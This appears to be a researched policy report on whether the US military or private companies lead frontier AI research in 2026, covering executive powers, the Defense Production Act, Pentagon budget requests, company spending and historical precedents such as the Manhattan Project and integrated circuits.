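# The US military and private companies in frontier AI research: who leads, and how an administration affects it

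## What it means to lead frontier AI, and who the actors are

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI of its time and the research that produces its successors. In the United States, private companies build it, above all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the military is a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies. By May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified systems, according to *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

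Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that public money drove American advances in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas a few companies hold most of the ability to build new AI models and most of the knowledge of where they fail. Whether that will last under the second Trump administration, whose term ends in January 2029, depends partly on what an administration can do and partly on what "lead" means.

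### Four meanings of "lead"

A government could lead frontier AI by paying for the research, doing it with its own scientists and computers, deciding when a model gets trained, whoever trains it, or deciding who may use the model afterwards. Companies now do all four for their own models, mostly with investors' and customers' money, but these roles could easily be split among different actors.

The government can have the decisive say over who uses a frontier model even when a private company built it and chose when to train it, as happened for eighteen days in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, away from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer, and restored them only after the department lifted the restriction on June 30.

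The government has intervened least in decisions about when to train a model. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary way for companies to show officials their models before release, but it gave those officials no say over whether a company trains a model.

### The actors

The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. Its main AI office, known as the Chief Digital and AI Office until autumn 2026 and now as the Super Intelligence Office, deploys AI across the department. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a private company, Palantir, built the Pentagon's flagship AI platform, the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders follow a battlefield and combine intelligence from many sources. The department has also begun to deploy what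 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes as military-tuned frontier models. Tuning adapts an existing model, which is a much smaller task than building one.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), pays universities and companies to work on hard problems. Its AI Forge program, run jointly with the National Science Foundation and a Commerce Department testing center, brings universities, frontier AI companies and security officials into one forum. DARPA (2026) justifies the program by arguing that industry underfunds some security problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The program's design suggests that companies lead frontier AI research. DARPA, which funded the early internet, is focusing here on work that companies neglect, and it wants them involved because some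 of the research needs what its announcement calls "massive scale".

The intelligence agencies are users, testers and, on a smaller scale, funders:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has a key role in the new voluntary testing program. One of its top officials wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency has also reportedly used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.
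- IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, launched five AI research programs in April 2026, as Smith (2026), in *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*, reports. They pay industry to build prototypes.
- The FBI and the office of the Director of National Intelligence have presidential instructions to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier companies, which DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, describes.

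The Energy Department owns a network of national laboratories with large computers and specialized data. Some of these laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore in California, design nuclear weapons, but the department is civilian. An AI project at one of them would therefore formally be civilian government work, even if weapons scientists joined it.

The Commerce Department matters because it controls exports and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to take part. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a department page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined them appeared in 2026 but was taken down shortly afterwards.

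On the private side, model developers depend on cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, which rent out the data centers where models train and run. Some firms, such as Google, are both developers and cloud providers. The essay in The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators". Its only evidence is that Amazon reportedly alerted officials to a way around Fable 5's safeguards before the June restriction. One episode is thin support for a general role, but it shows that a third party can prompt the government to act against a developer.

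### From customer to owner

Public argument tends to jump from "the government buys AI" to "the government nationalizes AI". There is a lot of room in between.

1. **Customer.** The state buys a product on terms that both sides accept. It can bargain over those terms or walk away, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in early 2026 began as a dispute of this kind.
2. **Evaluator.** Officials test a model before the public gets it. The June order offers companies a 30-day voluntary route for this, with classified tests and promises of confidentiality.
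3. **Regulator.** The state attaches legal conditions to a model's training, release or use. The administration says it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a preference the vice president repeated in September, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. The June export controls sit awkwardly beside that preference.
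4. **Shareholder.** The state holds part of the company. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in early June 2026 the president expressed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies.
5. **Sole client.** The company stays private but builds a model to the government's order, much as a shipyard builds a submarine. No frontier developer is in this position.
6. **Owner.** The state takes over the company, or only its AI project.

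A higher number in this range does not always mean more government control. The Commerce Department held no shares in Anthropic when its order took two models off the market, which an ordinary minority shareholder could not have done. The Cairo Review essay calls growing control through the middle of this range "soft nationalization," and its author thinks it has already begun.

### A test for a government-led project

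The range is gradual, so any line across it is partly a matter of choice. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the report of a 2025 forecasting workshop, draws a usable one. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would produce the first AI system able to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. Their average estimate was about one in three. To make these estimates, they needed a definition of "government-led" that gave a yes-or-no answer.

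The project counts as government-led only if the government does both of the following:

- it decides whether and when the model's development starts and stops;
- it acquires the finished model, and so can decide how, or whether, to deploy it.

The government's formal authority to start and stop the work is enough, even if a company does all of it, including choosing the training data and writing the code. The government does not need the only copy of the model, as long as it can use its own copy as it sees fit.

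Two hypothetical cases in the report fall just short. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a leading company's training run, and the president can halt the run over safety or security concerns. The president never does, and the company finishes and deploys its model without interference. This is more power than any president has over AI today, but the government never gets the model, so the case fails on acquisition. The report finds no other fault with the case, which seems too lenient, because a president who can only stop a run cannot make a reluctant company start one.

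In the other case, a law requires any company that trains a model with certain features, such as military importance, to give the government a copy. The military might then have the same model as the company that built it, but the case fails on control of development because the company chose what to build and when, and could have chosen to build nothing.

If the government held both powers, the project could pass to it even while the company remained privately owned. The 2026 arrangements fall well short of either case, since companies show their models to officials voluntarily and the officials cannot halt training.

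The definition doesn't consider funding. A government could fund an entire project without meeting the definition, or meet it while funding very little. The definition also excludes a government that buys the breakthrough system after a company has finished it, or that later builds a better one. This may be too strict for someone who cares mainly about which weapons the military ends up with. But it seems about right for judging who leads the research, because the Pentagon already buys finished products.

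A project that passes could take any of five forms. The government might coordinate two or more laboratories in a consortium, or do all the work in one government laboratory. It might hire a willing company or compel an unwilling one. Or it might nationalize a project midway, either by absorbing the whole company or by moving only the partly trained model to a government laboratory. A laboratory counts as a "government laboratory" here if an agency owns a majority of it or officials make up most of its management or board. Lawrence Livermore qualifies even though a private partner operates it.

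Whether such a project is military is a separate question, which the workshop settled by asking whose officials make most of the decisions about development and deployment. If Pentagon officials do, the project is under military control, even if Congress authorized it and the Energy Department lent the computers.

### What a president can do alone

An executive order binds federal agencies, but its power is limited. In September 2026, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and job titles, and the Pentagon's AI office changed its name accordingly. Existing AI regulations did not change, because changing them takes legislation, as Vincent notes, and so does formally renaming the Department of Defense.

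Procurement extends an administration's influence further, because companies want government contracts. A president's appointees decide what to buy and on what terms. In January 2026, for example, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Choosing these appointees also gives a president influence, though the Senate must confirm the most senior ones.

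The government's main tool for dealing with an unwilling company is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The law covers more than military equipment, and its application to AI "can be substantial", according to *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Three parts of the law are still in effect, and they differ a lot in how much power they give the government.

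Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from businesses. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, under an order since rescinded.

Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) supports expanded production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock under this title. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) points out that the law does not expressly mention buying shares.

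Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government compel companies to act. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three demands the government might make of an AI company. It can require the company to fill government orders first for a product it already sells, as agencies routinely do. It might also demand the same model without the company's restrictions on use. Both sides have a case there, though Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording arguably favors the government. The government has a weaker case for demanding that the company retrain its model. The law's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but the text does not clearly say that a company must make something it does not already make, and the default regulations let companies refuse such orders. Courts have had little occasion to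 settle these questions because the government has barely used the law's broadest power, to allocate goods and facilities, since the Korean War.

The Act is better suited to obtaining a model than to directing its creation, and a government-led project needs to do both. A threat to use the Act may still work on a company that doesn't want to risk a court ruling.

The Act also does not let a president seize a company. The original law included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

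### What needs Congress

The Defense Production Act depends on Congress, which has renewed it at least 53 times and let it lapse briefly in late 2025. The current extension expires with a stopgap funding law on December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of that law, *Division A*. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would renew the Act until 2031 and confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Because the president declares national emergencies, that limit is looser than it sounds.

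Money is the firmest constraint. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap law, which passed 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, generally bars the Pentagon from using the funds to start new programs. A president who decided this autumn that the military should train its own frontier model would have had to fit the work into an existing program or wait. A new cabinet department would need a statute as well as a budget.

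Ownership is the hardest to get without Congress. Buying a leading AI company would take an enormous appropriation, and seizing one would need legal authority that the president lacks. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress, even in wartime. The government can still buy minority stakes, as the MP Materials purchase showed. The House bill would limit this by barring any share purchase under the Act that left the government with 15 percent or more of a company.

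## Money, computing power and models: what the figures show

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. According to the Congressional Research Service, that was 44 percent more than Congress had provided for 2026. The $1.5 trillion that officials usually quote also covers defense work outside the department, such as the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs.

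The Pentagon wanted $1.1 trillion of this to come through the annual spending bills and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. Nearly all the new money for drones and AI computing was in the $350 billion. Jules Hurst, then the acting comptroller, said the department had used reconciliation for one-time increases and fast-changing technology because it would give the department more freedom over when to commit the money. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* called relying on reconciliation a gamble, since Democrats might win a chamber of Congress in November.

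### Most of the "AI" money was for drones

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts AI and drones under one heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", totaling $102.5 billion. More than half of that, $53.6 billion, is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon team that tests drones with their makers and works out how to use them together. The base budget would add about $1 billion, bringing the group's total to $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026.

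All of this sits in the Pentagon's research and development account, which makes it look more like laboratory work than it is. The overview divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles;
- $14.4 billion for defenses against enemy drones, at more than 250 sites;
- $13.5 billion for logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms;
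- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software and interfaces that let drones operate as a group;
- $4.3 billion for operators, exercises and upkeep.

The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is the closest to AI research, but it is mostly about controlling machines and connecting them to one another. In DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, defended the use of research money. He argued that drones change within weeks, so the group will buy small lots and keep improving them instead of settling on one design. His argument is a reasonable case for flexible funding, but it has little to do with building general-purpose models.

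### Three prices for the same AI program

The request also contained a new program called "sovereign AI infrastructure". Published accounts of its size range from $4.2 billion to $46 billion, and the comptroller's documents settle the matter at $46.0 billion. An attached spreadsheet divides the total among three accounts:

- $29.5 billion for equipment purchases by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central staff;
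- $12.3 billion for operations at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks;
- $4.2 billion for equipment purchases by the same agency.

The reports with smaller figures each covered a real part of the program. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* counted only the one procurement line that carries the program's name. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* described the $29.5 billion part, which the Pentagon calls the AI Arsenal initiative. That part is easy to miss because it appears in the budget under the heading "Major Equipment, OSD".

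The money would buy data centers and the chips to fill them. Different parts of the military now buy small clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, as needed. The comptroller's overview calls this inefficient and unsustainable. The AI Arsenal would replace these clusters with an initial fleet of AI supercomputers and hardened buildings at several sites, secure enough for highly classified work. The wider program also includes regional computing centers near military commands, as well as containers of computing equipment that troops can take into the field. "Sovereign" mostly means that the government owns the hardware, although contractors would own and operate some of the facilities.

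It is unclear whether the Pentagon would train frontier models on these machines. The overview mentions a "strategic training core", but gives neither its size nor the models it would train. The department could use it only to tune companies' models on classified data. An unsigned online analysis, *FY 2027 Department of War Budget*, quotes budget language promising "access to the latest models from the top American frontier AI labs". If that is the plan, the military would own more of the computers but still get its best models from companies.

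### What Congress had approved by December 2026

Congress had approved none of the $350 billion by early December, and the prospects were poor. The House passed a budget framework by two votes after Republican leaders proposed $60 billion for defense, about $290 billion less than the White House wanted. The Senate did not vote on a framework before the midterm elections, which Democrats won. On November 12 President Trump told Senate Republicans to move the full package "IMMEDIATELY", but its main obstacles had come from his own party, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*.

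A week later, House Republicans had largely given up. Many did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). He thought a much smaller bill might still be possible, to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. AI data centers would not fit that purpose well.

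A draft bill from Senate appropriators would move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. It includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG, which is a small part of what the group wanted but more than ten times its 2026 budget.

The draft cannot fund the sovereign AI program at close to its planned size. It provides $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense system and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters, all of which the administration had wanted to fund mainly through reconciliation. If those sums and DAWG's $3 billion all count toward the $69 billion, about $10 billion is left for everything else. Even if all of that went to sovereign AI, it would cover less than a quarter of the program.

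A stopgap law froze the Pentagon's spending levels through December 11 (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). The law also barred new programs, which excluded sovereign AI infrastructure because it had no earlier budget to continue. On December 8, House appropriators released another stopgap that would fund military construction, veterans and Congress itself for the full year but leave the main defense bill for later (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a defense policy bill with the same date, would authorize military programs, but the Pentagon could not spend money on them without an appropriation.

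Approval would not have guaranteed quick spending either. Congress gave the Pentagon separate reconciliation money in 2025, and almost a year later the department had committed only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee's larger complaint is that one-time money gives suppliers no reason to expand for the long term. The same problem applies to data centers, which need electricity, repairs and new chips long after the first purchase.

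### What the companies spend

The largest cloud companies planned to spend far more on equipment and buildings in 2026 than the Pentagon requested for its whole AI program. Early in the year, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast $175–185 billion, and Meta $115–135 billion. Microsoft, which uses a different financial year, spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

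Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend at least $490 billion. The Pentagon's entire procurement request for 2027, which covers every ship, missile, aircraft and computer, was $413 billion, including reconciliation money it is unlikely to get. The companies' totals cover more than frontier AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and all three buy computers for ordinary products. But much of the growth comes from AI data centers, and the companies did not need Congress to approve that spending.

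Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The filing also disclosed about $895 billion of spending commitments over the coming years, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic mostly rents its computers, and much of this money will go to companies that build data centers, so adding the commitments to the cloud companies' capital spending would count some of the same computers twice.

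The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth at most $200 million each. Anthropic took in nearly that much on an average day in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17 billion. A contract may still matter to a company for access, reputation or influence, but the Pentagon would have to offer much more before a leading developer depended on it financially.

### Who owns the computers and produces the models

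Ownership of AI computing has moved from governments and universities to companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems, collected for the research institute Epoch AI. Companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The exact shares are uncertain because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but the change is large enough that its direction is probably correct.

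As of March 2025, the most powerful known machine was Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis. It had about 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. The leading government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. El Capitan exists largely to simulate nuclear weapons, so training a frontier model on it would take it away from that work.

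These figures are a year and a half old, which is a long time in AI. But companies have kept spending on this scale since then, so the government is unlikely to have caught up.

Companies also produce most of the models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" because a model can qualify if researchers cite it widely or many people use it. A count of frontier models alone would probably favor companies even more, since these are the most expensive to train. Such counts leave out any models that governments have kept secret.

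### How much of the request could train a frontier model?

The Pentagon's AI funding total changes greatly when drones are excluded. A generous total that includes them is $123.5 billion. It combines $102.5 billion for technology and autonomy with $21 billion that Hurst described as going to munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Most of this money could not be used to train a model under any interpretation.

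| Part of the request | Billions of dollars | Use for training frontier models |
|---|---:|---|
| Munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems | 21.0 | None; this buys weapons and defenses |
| DAWG's reconciliation request | 53.6 | Almost none; this mostly buys drones, defenses and logistics |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Unknown; the details are classified |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | 0.5 | Little; these apply AI to cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
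| Sovereign AI: operations | 12.3 | Some; this could pay for running computers, as well as for services and software |
| Sovereign AI: equipment | 33.7 | The main possible source |

Subtracting the weapons, drones, classified work and applications leaves $46 billion. Subtracting operations as well leaves $33.7 billion for equipment, which is probably a better upper limit on training funds because the operations account would have to support everyday military use. The actual amount for training would be lower, since the $33.7 billion must also pay for secure buildings, regional centers and portable equipment. The overview does not give the training core's share. If it were half, which is only a guess, the core would get about $17 billion.

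Alphabet makes a fair comparison because it develops frontier models and owns the data centers where it trains them. Its planned capital spending for 2026 was about $180 billion. The Pentagon's full $33.7 billion is less than a fifth of that, and the $17 billion guess is about a tenth. Alphabet does not use all of its equipment to train models either, since much of it serves search, video and cloud customers. But it can move computers between training and these services as its needs change. It can also expect to make another large investment the following year, while the Pentagon requested exceptional funding for one year.

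A comparison with Anthropic's spending gives a similar result. The company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion, or roughly $70 billion a year at that pace. All the Pentagon's proposed AI equipment would cost about as much as Anthropic spends in six months. This comparison is rougher because Anthropic's costs include salaries and the computing that serves its customers, while the Pentagon would keep its equipment for several years.

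Still, $33.7 billion is nearly five times what the hardware in Colossus had cost as of March 2025, when it was the largest known AI supercomputer in the world. If Congress had approved the request, the Pentagon could probably have bought enough computing power to train a model that would have been at the frontier in 2025. So it is too strong to say that the military could not afford to try.

Keeping up would have been harder, because a final training run is only part of the cost of a frontier model. Developers first run many experiments to find out what works. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Most of that $5 billion went to experiments and other work besides the final training runs of released models. A military project would have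 had to commit its machines to experiments for years, while commanders wanted them for intelligence and planning. It would also have needed researchers who knew which experiments to run.

Some of the missing money could be elsewhere in the government. The unsigned budget analysis puts the Pentagon's total AI request at $58.5 billion but doesn't show how that figure was calculated. Even if the total is right and all of it were available for training, it would be about a third of Alphabet's capital spending. The Pentagon figures leave out the Energy Department's computers and its Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI for scientific research. Intelligence agencies also have classified budgets. A modest secret project might not show up in any of these figures, but one on the scale of the leading companies would be difficult to hide for long because it would need hundreds of megawatts of power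 and huge numbers of chips from the same few suppliers.

Spending is also a poor guide to control, as the June 2026 export order showed. The sovereign AI program could give the military more control even if it never trained a model. When the Pentagon uses a model on a company's computers, the company can cut off access. If the Pentagon ran a copy in its own data center, the company could withhold updates and sue over how the military used the model, but shutting it off would be much harder.

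## Past technologies: when the state led and when it bought

The US government used to spend more on research and development than companies did. In 1964 it paid for 67 percent of the country's R&D and businesses paid for 31 percent, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), a brief from NCSES, the federal agency that compiles science statistics. Businesses overtook the government in 1980 and have stayed ahead since. The latest official figures are for 2024, when the federal government paid for $185.9 billion of about $993 billion, or 18.7 percent, and businesses paid for 75 percent, according to the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026).

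Federal research spending grew in dollars over those sixty years, but much more slowly than the economy. It fell from 1.86 percent of GDP to 0.63 percent, while business funding roughly tripled as a share of GDP, to 2.54 percent. The 2024 figures are estimates. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) also warns that some companies have stopped counting expenses that never met the definition of research, which makes the federal share of research funding look a little larger. The small rise in that share since 2022, when it was 18.4 percent, may therefore come only from the change in counting.

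The military's share has fallen even further. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, puts defense at about 85 percent of federal research funding in the Sputnik era and roughly 49 percent today. Combined with the official totals, those figures mean the military paid for a little over half of all American research in 1957 and about 9 percent in 2023.

But a national average is a weak guide to any one technology. The government still pays for more basic research than businesses do, and it could lead in a single field by concentrating its money there.

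### Thirty-five innovations in five classes

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by the organizers of the 2025 forecasting workshop, reviews 35 American technologies to count how often the government led. It classifies a technology as government-led only if the government both controlled its development and acquired the result. The organizers took the cases from lists that other researchers had compiled for different purposes, which limited their chances to pick convenient ones. They dropped technologies with partly or wholly foreign origins, including railways, antibiotics and the Human Genome Project.

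Each class has something in common with advanced AI.

| Class | Where the cases came from | Why the class might matter for AI | Government-led | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| General-purpose technologies | A 2005 book on technologies with uses across the economy | Broad use promises private profit | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | A 2021 list of difficult technologies that a serious field was trying to build | An uncertain payoff can deter companies | 63% | 5 of 8 |
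| Dual-use technologies | A 2014 article on technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | Companies and the state both want them | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | A 2024 database, cut to projects costing over 0.1% of GDP | Governments have more money than any one company | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI developments | Epoch AI's historically significant US models with over 1,000 citations | Private development in the past may favor more of it | 23% | 3 of 13 |

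The last column gives the smallest number of cases that would produce each percentage. Those numbers add up to 42, so some of the 35 technologies must belong to more than one class. The classes are also small enough for one judgment call to matter. If the dual-use class has seven members, reclassifying one would change that class's percentage by 14 points.

Treating AI as a megaproject gives a starting estimate of 78 percent, while treating it as a continuation of past AI research gives 23 percent. The simple average of all five classes is 52 percent, which rises to 60 percent without past AI and falls to 46 percent without megaprojects.

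The organizers also built a tool that uses linear regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that the government leads. With equal weights, it predicts a 59 percent chance for a technology that has all five features, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent. Most workshop participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the interval is wide enough to be consistent with most forecasts.

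The megaproject figure probably deserves less weight than the others, because it is relevant only if the government can outspend any company, which is no longer true in AI. The threshold for a megaproject, 0.1 percent of GDP, was about $29 billion in 2024, and Alphabet plans about six times that in capital spending for 2026. The past-AI figure may instead understate the government's role, because the organizers kept only widely cited models and nobody can cite a secret government system.

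Selection bias is a problem for all five classes because lists of innovations leave out projects that produced nothing, whether an agency or a company ran them. The people who compile these lists are also likely to remember enormous successes like the atomic bomb. One participant pointed out that government-led projects have been rarer since the Cold War.

When the government did lead, it most often formed a consortium or hired a private contractor. Another participant noted that the data contained no nationalizations. After the workshop, the organizers found that the military or an intelligence agency had controlled 77 percent of the government-led projects, on a simple average across the classes.

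### The Manhattan Project: one customer and a reluctant contractor

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and people who want a state AI project often borrow its name. Scientists had warned since 1939 that Germany might be working on such a weapon. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval to build an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army tested one in July 1945.

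The government paid for the entire Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate, which covered costs only to 1944, was about $148 million. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check".

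Companies did much of the building for the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, wanted the chemical company DuPont to design, build and operate the plutonium plants. DuPont hesitated because the work went far beyond its experience and its engineers thought regular production by 1945 was unlikely, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history. DuPont eventually agreed, but took only its costs plus one dollar because its leaders feared being accused of war profiteering, as they had been after the First World War. The government kept the patents and covered any losses.

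In return, DuPont insisted on complete control of the plutonium work, and the scientists who had started it took a subordinate role. Roosevelt and the Army decided whether to build a bomb and who would have it, while DuPont decided how to run the plants. The project still passes the workshop's test, which doesn't cover day-to-day management.

Neither DuPont nor the Army kept its role for long. In September 1945, DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement, and it left the following year despite a plea from the secretary of war. It returned in 1950 to build and run new reactors in South Carolina, but only after President Truman confirmed in writing that national security required them.

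The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created a five-member civilian commission to take over the atomic bomb project from the Army. The commission would own all fissionable material and any plant that could produce enough of it for a bomb. The act also gave the armed forces a liaison committee. If the committee objected to one of the commission's actions, the secretary of war or the navy could take the dispute to the president.

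Private companies got a larger role in 1954, when Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* attributes the change in political climate to two developments. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, which weakened the case for extreme secrecy, and congressional Republicans, who had long wanted private ownership of nuclear facilities, now had a Republican president in Dwight Eisenhower. The change of administration therefore helped move nuclear technology toward private hands, but the move also required an act of Congress and came eight years after the original law.

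### Integrated circuits: the military as first buyer

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The military badly wanted smaller and more reliable electronics in the 1950s, and each service paid for its own approach. The Army spent $26 million on a program of tiny modules. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, points out that the integrated circuit fit none of these programs. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working circuit in 1958 without government money. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent for a version that companies could mass-produce.

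Military demand still influenced the invention of the integrated circuit. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, compares the prospect of large contracts to a prize that led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in something the military would want. The Air Force then gave the company $1.15 million to develop the circuits further.

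Air Force Systems Command claimed that the government played a larger part. In a foreword to the command's own history of the integrated circuit, General Bernard Schriever stressed the financial and technical risk and the contribution of government laboratories. The Air Force had an obvious interest in telling it that way. Both accounts can be true if companies invented the circuit and the Air Force helped make it reliable.

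For integrated circuits, the government mattered most as a customer. Early circuits sold for many times the price of the parts they replaced, and IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against them for its new 360 computers. Missile and spacecraft designers were willing to pay more to save weight and power, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. In 1962, NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

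In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States, for $4 million. In 1968 it bought $115 million worth, but this was only 37 percent of the market, and by 1978 its share was 10 percent. The military kept buying more chips, but other buyers' purchases grew much faster. Estimates for individual years vary. For 1964, Slomovic gives a government share of 85 percent, while Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) put military sales at about 65 percent, though both figures are consistent with the decline.

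Military orders helped cause that growth. Each doubling of total output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, so early government purchases made chips cheap enough for ordinary products. By 1965 a simple circuit for industrial use cost a dollar, whereas many early ones had cost over $100. The military also insisted on a second supplier for each design, which forced companies to share what they knew with competitors.

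By the 1970s, military-grade chips often performed worse than commercial ones. To catch up, the Pentagon started a program to develop very high-speed circuits. It expected the program to cost a little over $200 million over six years, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. According to Slomovic, the first phase met its technical goals, but Mowery concludes that the program as a whole failed to meet its objectives in a market that commercial buyers dominated by then.

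Intel, already a leading chipmaker, refused to take part, partly because security rules might have limited what it could sell. Bell Labs had the same worry in 1948. It told the military about the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly, because it feared officials would classify it. It could wait that long because it had paid for the research itself.

The US government paid for much of the early work on computers but lost its lead once businesses wanted them. The Army paid for ENIAC, the first fully electronic American digital computer, and the government funded at least 19 computer projects between 1945 and 1955. Military sponsors circulated the designs widely because they thought developing the technology would take a whole industry. By 1966 the government had no more than 10 percent of the computers in the country.

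### Strategic Computing: the military tries to lead AI

Strategic Computing is the closest precedent for a military attempt to lead AI. DARPA ran the program from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion on it. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, the program grew out of fear of a large Japanese computing project, which alarmed the United States much as Sputnik had in 1957. DARPA was already the country's largest single funder of computer science when the program began.

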